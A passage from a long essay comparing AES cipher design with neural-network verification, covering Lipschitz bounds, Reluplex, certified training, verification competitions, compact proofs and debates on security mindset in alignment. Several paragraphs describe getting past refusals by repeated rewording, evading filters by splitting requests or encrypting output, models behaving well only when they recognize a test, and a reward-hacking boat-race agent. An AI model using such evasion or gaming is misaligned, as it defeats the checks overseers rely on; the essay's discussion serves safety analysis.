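‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K* ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖

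for all inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, where the double bars measure length. A matrix can stretch a difference by at most a certain factor, its spectral norm, and ReLU never stretches one. For a simple network, multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives a bound for the whole.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced such a limit throughout training, in transformers with up to 145 million weights. Their methods repeatedly shrink a weight matrix in the directions where it stretches its input too much. They also had to change the residual connections and the attention, because standard attention has no Lipschitz bound.

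With a bound below 10, the largest model predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text correctly, while an ordinary model of the same size predicted 39.4%. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. The model's actual behaviour was much less extreme than this bound suggests. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

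The bound is loose because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, even though there may be no input that is the worst case for every layer. The AES trail bound also multiplies factors, one per active S-box, but these are probabilities below 1, so extra rounds strengthen it. A useful network layer usually stretches some differences, so extra layers weaken the network's bound.

Lipschitz bounds work better for small image classifiers. Newhouse and colleagues trained two that each got about 45% of the pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The one with a bound of 15.2 was more robust to deliberately altered pictures than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. For text, even a low bound would be less informative, because the distance between two inputs doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer should change. Inserting "not" into an instruction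 should change the answer completely, while correcting a spelling mistake should not change it at all.

### Why checking a trained network is hard

If a property depends on the particular weights, someone has to check the network after training. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for 45 small networks that steer drones away from other aircraft. The networks came from an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, where they replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

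Engineers had tested the ACAS Xu table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs and may fail on some that lie between the tested ones. A checker can cover all inputs at once because a ReLU network is linear as long as each ReLU stays either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and standard methods can check each one quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

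Katz and colleagues also proved that no clever method is likely to be fast on every network, because a network can encode hard logical puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has to choose a 0 or 1 for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to be 1 (or 0, where the condition specifies it). The proof turns such a puzzle into a network as follows:

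1. For every condition, one ReLU computes *y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)), where the *q*s are the three variables. The result is 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 if none is.
2. Where a condition requires a variable to be 0, the network uses 1 − *q* in place of *q*.
3. The output adds up the *y*s. It can equal the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution.

A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT formula, with a few extra ReLUs that force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking which outputs any ReLU network can reach would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier to check.

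The ACAS Xu networks were easier to check. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' checker, lets some ReLUs be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a violation, and repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest, and for every property the splits were nested far less than 300 deep.

Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, in either of two kinds of situation. It proved another property, about distant and slow aircraft, on 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. Katz and colleagues acknowledged one weakness in these results. Reluplex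 calculates with rounded numbers, and they measured the rounding error but did not prove that it could never matter.

### Interval bounds

A cheaper method is to push a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take the small network

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

with *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The smallest possible *y* seems to be 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the largest 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

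The true range is narrower. Both ReLUs are always on, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method gave a range twice as wide because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, even though both depend on the same *x*₁ and *x*₂. The wider range is correct but loose. It proves that *y* never falls below 0.5, but not that *y* never falls below 0.7, although both are true.

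A checker that detects that both ReLUs are always on can simplify the formula first and get the exact range. If *x*₁ instead lies between 0.3 and 0.7, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ can be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, and the second ReLU may be on or off. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable. The checker has to consider two cases, *y* = 2*x*₂ when the ReLU is on and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ when it is off, and together they give a true range of 0.7 to 1.2. Only unstable ReLUs add cases, and each one can double the number.

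### Training networks that are easy to check

If unstable ReLUs make checking slow, a developer can train the network to have fewer of them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the loss for every ReLU:

−tanh(1 + *u* × *l*),

where *u* and *l* are upper and lower bounds on the ReLU's input, estimated with intervals. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, the product is positive and the term is low. For the stable ReLU above, with bounds 0.3 and 0.7, the term is about −0.84. For the unstable one, with bounds −0.3 and 0.3, it is about −0.72, so training has a reason to change it.

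The researchers also made the networks sparser, by penalizing large weights and removing very small ones, so that checkers would have fewer numbers to deal with. Sparsity also makes a network easier for people to read. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to prove for each image that no change of up to 0.1 in any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, would alter the network's answer.

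| Training method, each adding to the one above | Correct on unaltered images | Images proved safe | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on deliberately altered images | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on weights, small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 seconds |
| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Stability term | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 seconds |

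The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each instead of the two minutes used for the other rows. Sparsity accounts for most of the improvement. The stability term made checking 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST, depending on the size of the allowed change, and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The stability term reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10. For changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, it raised the share of images proved safe from 7.1% to 20.3%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network may need more unstable ReLUs to classify such images well. If every ReLU were stable over all inputs, the network would be a single linear function.

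Xiao and colleagues call their approach co-design, and it resembles the way cipher designers work. Daemen and Rijmen also gave up some options, such as key-dependent matrices, to make a proof possible. But a cipher designer fixes each part and then proves the bound once, while Xiao's method only makes a checker more likely to succeed on each image.

Certified training goes further and puts the bound itself into the loss. If the inputs to a layer have centre *μ* and radius *r*, the outputs *Wx* + *b* have

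centre *Wμ* + *b* and radius |*W*|*r*,

where |*W*| is the matrix *W* without its minus signs. In the example, the two ReLUs have centres 1.5 and 0.5 and radii of 0.2 each. The last layer subtracts the centres to get 1, but adds the radii to get 0.4. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, the method carries such ranges through to the last layer and computes lower limits on the margins by which the right label beats each of the others. If every margin stays positive, no allowed change can alter the answer. Training then raises these lower limits directly, which favours networks whose ranges stay narrow.

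All recent leading methods of certified training are based on interval bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Tighter bounds exist, but in 2021 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues reported that training with them often gives worse results, and traced this to loss functions that are harder to optimize by gradient descent. Certified training also lowers accuracy. Xiao and colleagues list an early network from Matthew Mirman and colleagues that classified 54% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and provably kept the right answer on 35% of the pictures under changes of about 8 levels. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% right, but have almost no provable resistance to changes of this size.

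### What checkers can handle

Researchers have compared their checkers in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools worked on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds the outputs with linear functions, which are tighter than intervals, and splits unstable ReLUs where those bounds aren't enough. Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

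The competition's test problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, nine years after Reluplex. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, and its problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole picture. There are also two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 pictures, about 60% of them correctly. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. GPT-3 has over two million times as many. For the transformers, the checkers had 100 seconds per picture to prove that changing each brightness value by at most one level leaves the answer the same.

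Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the competition depends partly on trust. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points. A tool that reports a violation must produce an input that shows it, but a tool that reports a proof keeps its points unless another tool finds an input that violates the property.

Most checkers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones, so rounding can move an output across a limit it is very close to. In 2026 the organizers tightened their rules because a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. AES avoids this problem because it works on bits and never rounds.

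A property such as monotonicity can be built into a network or checked after training. Several problems in the competition involve checking whether a trained network is monotone, for instance whether a database network always predicts more results for a larger query. A network with no negative weights would not need this check, but the database problem uses ordinary networks and specifies ranges of inputs on which to check them.

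Most of the image problems cover only the neighbourhood of one picture, so a proof for one photograph of a cat does not cover the next. The AES bound, by contrast, covers every pair of blocks. Katz and colleagues formulated a similar global claim for networks, that any two inputs within a certain distance of each other get similar outputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) adds that until recently these training methods could handle few activation functions other than ReLU.

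### Proofs that use an explanation

The checkers above search through cases without using an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could shorten the search. They trained a transformer with one attention head to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and it was correct 99.92% of the time. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to.

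The proofs by Gross and colleagues have two parts. The first is an argument, valid for any weights, that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy. The second is the result of that calculation for a particular network's weights. Because the argument doesn't depend on the weights, the team could reuse it on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. The AES proof has the same form, because the two-round theorem holds for any linear layer and the designers then calculate the branch number of one particular matrix.

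| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Middle-sized | The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Short | The full explanation of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The first proof consists of running the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. The second relies on the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. So if the network is right on every simplified version of a sequence, containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the full sequence. The short proof groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

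Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely, and so were better explained by it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations. An explanation scores higher when its bound is tighter and its proof is shorter. The pruned circuits that Drori criticized would probably score badly, because a proof has to account for every part of the network, including the parts that pruning removed.

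The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with one dominant pattern plus small irregular remainders. When the researchers replaced each matrix with its dominant pattern and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ has the same cause. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

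Researchers later extended compact proofs to transformers that perform modular addition and related algebraic tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) argues that the key bottleneck for larger models is writing the proofs by hand. It proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several layers. So far the method covers only tasks for which people can state the right answer exactly.

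### The specification problem

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Cryptographers have one for block ciphers, since no attacker should be able to tell the cipher *E*, run with a random secret key, from a random shuffling *π* of all blocks. They measure how well an attacker *A* can tell the two apart by the advantage

Adv(*A*) = |P(*A* guesses "cipher" when given *E*) − P(*A* guesses "cipher" when given *π*)|.

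The cipher meets the target if no attacker with a realistic amount of time and data has more than a tiny advantage. Nobody has proved this for AES. Proving it for a family of ciphers with ever longer keys would show that problems like 3-SAT have no fast general solution, which mathematicians have failed to prove for over fifty years. But cryptographers agree on the target, which is defined only in terms of the cipher, the key and the attacker's resources.

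Alignment has no comparable property to prove. Whether a network does what its users intend depends on people's intentions and on the effects of its answers, and neither is part of the network's input or output. The same code may help an engineer test a hospital's computers or help a criminal break into them.

Even for ACAS Xu, with five inputs and five outputs, the engineers had trouble writing down what they wanted. Katz and colleagues checked a seemingly obvious requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 could violate it. The researchers concluded that this behaviour was acceptable because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advice, which might have been to turn. In the case where a network disagreed with the table, they concluded that the network was wrong.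 The checker could find both conflicts, but people had to decide whether to correct the network or what it was checked against.

Specifications for images replace the real goal with something measurable. A classifier should give the same answer whenever a picture still shows the same thing, but a specification such as "no pixel changes by more than 8 levels" leaves out rotation, shadows and a different camera. In one competition problem, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and the checker has to prove that the distance is right. No formula can calculate the distance from a picture, so a second trained network estimates it, and the proof is only as reliable as that network's estimates. A developer who defined harmful text as whatever a trained filter flags would have an exact specification with the same weakness.

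One reply is to specify specific harms instead of good behaviour in general. Developers can already guarantee some narrow properties from outside the model. The program that runs a language model can set the probability of any token to zero to ensure that every answer follows a fixed format. A payment system can stop an AI agent from spending more than $100 a day. These guarantees hold for any weights, even those of a malicious model, but they cover only harm that passes through the controlled channel. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would extend such specifications to a formal model of the outside world.

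Narrow specifications for text are easier to evade. In 2023 David Glukhov and colleagues argued that no filter can reliably block forbidden meanings, partly because a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. A user could also ask the model to encrypt its answer with a good cipher, which is designed to make the result look random to anyone without the key, including the filter.

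Another reply is to compare two runs of the same network, which avoids defining the right answer. Monotonicity is a property of this kind. The competition's new specification format can express such properties directly. A developer might require, for example, that a model treat two requests alike if they differ only in whether they mention a test. This would address the worry that a model behaves well only when someone is watching, though people would still have to define which differences should not matter.

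Cryptographers didn't begin with a complete definition of security either. Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff defined the modern target for block ciphers only in the 1980s, after DES had become a standard. The AES trail bound is also a narrow specification, covering only two kinds of attack. Alignment researchers could similarly collect guarantees against particular failures, though they too might miss some.

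The general target helps cryptographers even when they can't prove that a cipher meets it. Wagner's attack on COCONUT98 was of a kind that the cipher's proof did not cover, yet everyone could agree that he had broken the cipher. By contrast, people may disagree about whether an AI system has failed when it does something that its specifications don't cover.

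## Does the cipher designers' argument apply to trained networks?

Ciphers and networks look alike in outline, but that is a poor reason to build networks the way people build ciphers. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a neural network would become intelligent because brains are networks too, pointing out that two things with one property in common need not share any other. A good reason would still hold if a round looked nothing like a layer. The cipher designers' reasons amount to four claims:

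1. When an intelligent opponent chooses the inputs, passing tests is weak evidence that a system is safe.
2. Strong evidence requires an analysis of how the system works.
3. People can analyze a system thoroughly only if someone chose its structure for that purpose.
4. A system can have such a structure and still do what people want from it.

Cryptographers have good evidence that these claims hold for ciphers, but people dispute all of them for neural networks. The hardest question is whether a network can be both analyzable and capable.

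### What passing tests can prove

Suppose a tester picks *n* prompts at random from ordinary use, and a model handles all of them well. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after three million tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one ordinary prompt in a million, which is good enough for many products.

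The result is much less useful if someone is looking for the failures. Yudkowsky explained why in two dialogues published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. In one of them, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a computer security expert called Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Someone who tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one.

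Attackers can often get past a language model's refusals without understanding how it works. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and an attacker rewords it 100 times, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts it is over 99%.

Coral also distinguishes between blocking the attacks one can imagine and removing the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a password file might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt and hide that key too. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, so the computer cannot recover the passwords, even for a thief who reads the whole disk. This shortens the argument for the system's safety. Daemen and Rijmen's decision to mix in the AES key only by XOR likewise shortened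 the argument for the cipher's security.

### In what sense a network is an opponent

Quintin Pope argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that lessons from computer security do not carry over to machine learning. He listed changes that neural networks tolerate. Engineers can swap two neighbouring layers of a transformer with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add together the resulting weight changes to get one model that is good at several of the tasks. By contrast, small changes can ruin a cryptographic scheme. For example, programmers add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and adding the salt after hashing makes it nearly useless.

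These observations concern average performance. A model that still predicts ordinary text well after someone swaps two of its layers could fail badly on rare prompts, and such experiments don't test for those failures.

Quintin Pope's stronger argument is about training. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat an alignment method, so he considers a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time to be close to a full solution. He accepts that users attack models after release, but says ChatGPT itself isn't trying to get around its restrictions. He also notes that torture or starvation could make any person act badly, so he judges a system by whether it avoids or seeks out the inputs that would corrupt it.

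He agrees that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent opponent, and thinks developers should avoid creating one rather than try to build defences that would hold against it. In the comments on *My Objections*, a critic wrote that security differs from ordinary engineering in that the system is "thinking back". The two agreed that a misaligned AI would think back and that the training process does not. But the critic saw training as a search for any program that scores well, and such a search can find programs the developer didn't want.

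There is good evidence that this happens. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race, and it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. Nobody had attacked the game, but the search found the gap between scoring points and winning a race. Coral also says that optimization matters more than the adversary.

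Developers need to guard against chosen inputs whether or not networks have hostile goals, because users who try to trick a released model are opponents in the sense that cryptographers assume. Hostile goals would make tests even less informative, because a capable model could behave well whenever it recognized a test. Quintin Pope's figure of 99% would be more reassuring if developers could tell whether their model was among the 1% that are bad. A company that trained 50 models using a method with that success rate would have a 39% chance of producing at least one bad model.

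*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for arguing through parables and analogies. The criticism is fair for some of their claims about what a superhuman AI would want, but it doesn't apply to the difference between random and chosen inputs, which follows from arithmetic.

### Can scrutiny replace analysis?

Cryptographers' confidence in AES comes partly from its trail bound and partly from more than twenty-five years in which experts have failed to break the full cipher in practice. Developers could hope to build similar confidence through red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave before its release.

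Failed attacks on AES are more informative than failed attacks on a language model. Analysts know how many rounds of AES their attacks reach, and they understand the attacks well enough to explain why one more round would stop them. A red team that fails to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave doesn't know how close it came. AES has also stayed the same since 2001, so the evidence from failed attacks accumulates. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the new weights may have weaknesses that the old ones lacked.

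Medicine is a more serious counterexample. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers still don't fully know how it works. Clinical trials are enough because the illness doesn't evolve in response to the drug. But bacteria can evolve resistance, and many antibiotics that passed their trials have stopped working against some strains. Statistics can therefore be strong evidence without analysis, as long as nothing is selecting the cases where the system fails.

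Another option is to combine many imperfect defences, as AI companies do when they add filters and monitoring to a trained model. If each of five independent layers misses one attack in ten, only one in 100,000 gets through all of them. If the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten still gets through. A developer needs some understanding of how the layers fail to tell which calculation applies. Coral warns that an amateur who applies twenty homemade codes in sequence gets a system that an NSA intern can crack in an afternoon. She accepts extra defences, but only behind a main one whose safety rests on a simple argument.

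### Does training undo a simple design?

The claim that someone must choose the structure is too strong. A system needs structure that people can find, whether or not anyone chose it. Nobody designed the solar system, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Neel Nanda's small transformer learned a tidy trigonometric method for modular addition that nobody had built into it. Choosing the structure in advance is still the surest way to get one that people can find.

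In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a post he labels as intuitive speculation, Wyeth (2025) argues that even a short, elegant learning algorithm would not produce a result that stays understandable. In his view, a learner can start out simple, but it becomes complicated as it learns, until its contents look like noise. Transformers already fit this description, since the code that trains them is fairly short.

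One of his arguments uses a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. Take any predictor *p* that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next bit, and define a new sequence by always doing the opposite:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts, so *p* gets every bit wrong. A program that produces this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than *p*. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex too.

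A commenter on Wyeth's post made the same point with the example that an AI has to know tires are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, the code becomes enormous. If they don't, the code has to be a learning algorithm that picks up the facts, like the one that produced GPT-3.

These arguments show that a capable system must contain a lot, but not that its contents must be disorderly. Wyeth points out that a perfectly compressed file looks like noise because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. But anyone with the right decompression program can recover an orderly document from the file. Trained networks are also far from perfectly compressed, since engineers routinely store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen and the networks lose little ability.

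Training also can't undo a property that the developer enforces at every step. For example, RevNets stay reversible, and OpenAI's weight-sparse models stay sparse. But training does undo any simplicity that the developer only starts with, so Wyeth is right that a short learning algorithm doesn't guarantee a safe result.

Another option is to train a network without requiring that it be easy to analyze, and explain it afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and the original would be unnecessary. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula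 depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend only on factors that correlate with race in the data, such as age and criminal history.

Her objection applies to explanations that imitate a model's outputs, not to those that prove one property. The theorem about 25 active S-boxes leaves out nearly everything about AES, including all 256 entries of the S-box, but it is exactly true. An explanation can be much smaller than the system and still be faithful if it describes only part of what the system does. However, the proof is short because Daemen and Rijmen designed the cipher to make it short.

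### Storing a world

AES encrypts all data the same way, whatever it means, so it needs no stored knowledge. A programmer can write the whole cipher, including its S-box, in a few kilobytes. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight, and much of this must hold facts about the world that nobody could derive from a formula.

Size alone doesn't prevent analysis, though. A bank's database may be larger than GPT-3, but a program can check in one pass that every account has an owner and that no withdrawal exceeds its limit, because it can check each entry separately. In a language model, the number of weights is less of a problem than their interactions, which multiply the cases to analyze, as unstable ReLUs do for a verifier. In AES, the linear layer keeps such interactions within limits that the cipher's designers could calculate.

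Developers could try to separate a network's stored facts from the computation that uses them. In 2021 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, a language model that looks up similar passages in a database of two trillion tokens while it writes. With 7.5 billion weights, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has about 23 times as many. People can read, correct or delete the passages in such a database. But the model's weights are still as hard to read as any others, and they carry out the computations that matter most for safety, such as those that determine how the model uses the facts.

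### The bitter lesson since 2019

The best-known argument that AI developers should not try to choose what goes on inside their systems is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity.

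Events since then have mostly supported Sutton. He wrote that modern vision networks kept only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture. In 2020 researchers at Google removed most of these by cutting pictures into squares and feeding them to an ordinary transformer. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures and better when trained on 300 million. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had the geometry of rotation built into its design. Its successor dropped this in 2024 and learned from randomly rotated examples instead. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. It also cites work on reinforcement learning in which general methods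 of stabilizing training did better than tricks specific to the field.

The chess program Stockfish is the closest case to design for analysis. For years it evaluated positions with handwritten formulas that people could read, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network trained to evaluate positions, which made the program much stronger, and by 2024 they had removed the handwritten formulas. The search around the network is still ordinary code.

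None of this shows that what a network learns has to be unreadable. Sutton argued against building in human knowledge, and a limit on the number of connections contains no knowledge of Python or English. It restricts the form of what a network can learn but leaves the content to training. However, convolution also restricted form, and it lost its advantage once researchers had enough data. Sutton's argument therefore suggests that readable designs will fall behind for a different reason. If a restriction makes each unit of computation less effective, the unrestricted model will perform better with any given amount of computation.

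Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold each year. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, so at that rate they would reach a given ability three to five years later. This estimate assumes that growth continues and that the ratio stays the same in larger models, which nobody has shown. A delay of that length might be acceptable for a system that runs a power station, but it would be hard to accept for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. Users would also pay more for every answer.

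### When readable models cost nothing

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her evidence comes mainly from predictions about people and equipment. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and she reports that a model with three rules predicts arrests equally well. It predicts an arrest within two years in the following cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
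- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

A short rule also leaves less room for mistakes. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each of the 130 inputs on a form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The various algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could understand its models, it noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have.

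She limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of offences. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where it is harder to say what "interpretable" means, but believes that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. People decided that age and past offences were worth recording before any algorithm was trained on the table, whereas a language model starts with tokens, and most of what it learns is which features of a text matter. Her results are therefore good evidence against using an opaque model where a short rule would do, but weak evidence about models that write essays or computer programs.

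### Speed and scope

AES is both fast and easy to analyze largely because it has few kinds of parts, and they repeat. Since 2010 many processors have had an instruction that performs a full AES round, and a single core can encrypt several gigabytes per second. Analyzing a cipher also establishes the property its users want, because a cipher is useful only if it resists attack. In a language model, however, ability and safety are different properties, and a developer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

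Restrictions that reduce a network's efficiency only a little, such as bilinear layers, make only one part of a transformer readable. People can follow the computation of weight-sparse models furthest, but those models are the least efficient.

Cryptographers have also been unwilling to give up unlimited speed for analysis. In 1986 Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a generator of random-looking bits with a stronger kind of security argument than AES has. Anyone who could predict its output efficiently could also solve a problem closely related to factoring large numbers. The generator repeatedly squares a number hundreds of digits long to get a few bits at a time, so it is far slower than AES, and almost nobody encrypts data with it. NIST also chose Rijndael over Serpent, which had a larger security margin but ran more slowly in software. Cipher designers have shown that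 the right structure can make analysis possible with little loss of speed, but users will accept only a small slowdown for it.

In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that robustness always requires giving something up, because any careful method can be made faster by leaving out the care. This is true even of AES, which would run over 40% faster with seven rounds than with ten. Coral, a character in the dialogue, adds that secure systems have to do less. She says that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers review its code with unusual care, "can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does", referring to a popular general-purpose system. A block cipher does one small job, whereas people value language models because they attempt almost anything. The method that works for ciphers may therefore first become practical for networks that also do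 one job, such as those that steer drones away from other aircraft.

### Does every regularity have an explanation?

Even with unlimited computation, analysis would fail if a network behaved well for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested, in his no-coincidence principle, that if something outrageously unlikely turns out to be true in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if mathematicians found that one digit made up far more than a tenth of the digits of π, they would look for an explanation.

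A regularity can have an explanation long before anyone has a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* discusses an example from number theory. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in a certain sense those that leave 3 are more common, as the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in the nineteenth century. The squares of odd primes always leave a remainder of 1, and in the formulas that count primes, these squares take up part of the share of the primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understand this reason well but can prove the bias only by assuming strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unsolved.

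The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on alignment, wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. Its conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a block of bits through many small reversible steps, like a cipher with a fixed key. For a circuit on 3*n* bits, the question is whether any input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ inputs that do. For *n* = 10, that is about 1,000, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

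The conjecture says that whenever a circuit does have none, there is a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that takes the circuit and a string of advice, and two conditions hold:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of moderate length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the explanation. It can fall short of a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the property. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* describes the conjecture as an assumption that ARC's plan for explaining neural networks might need.

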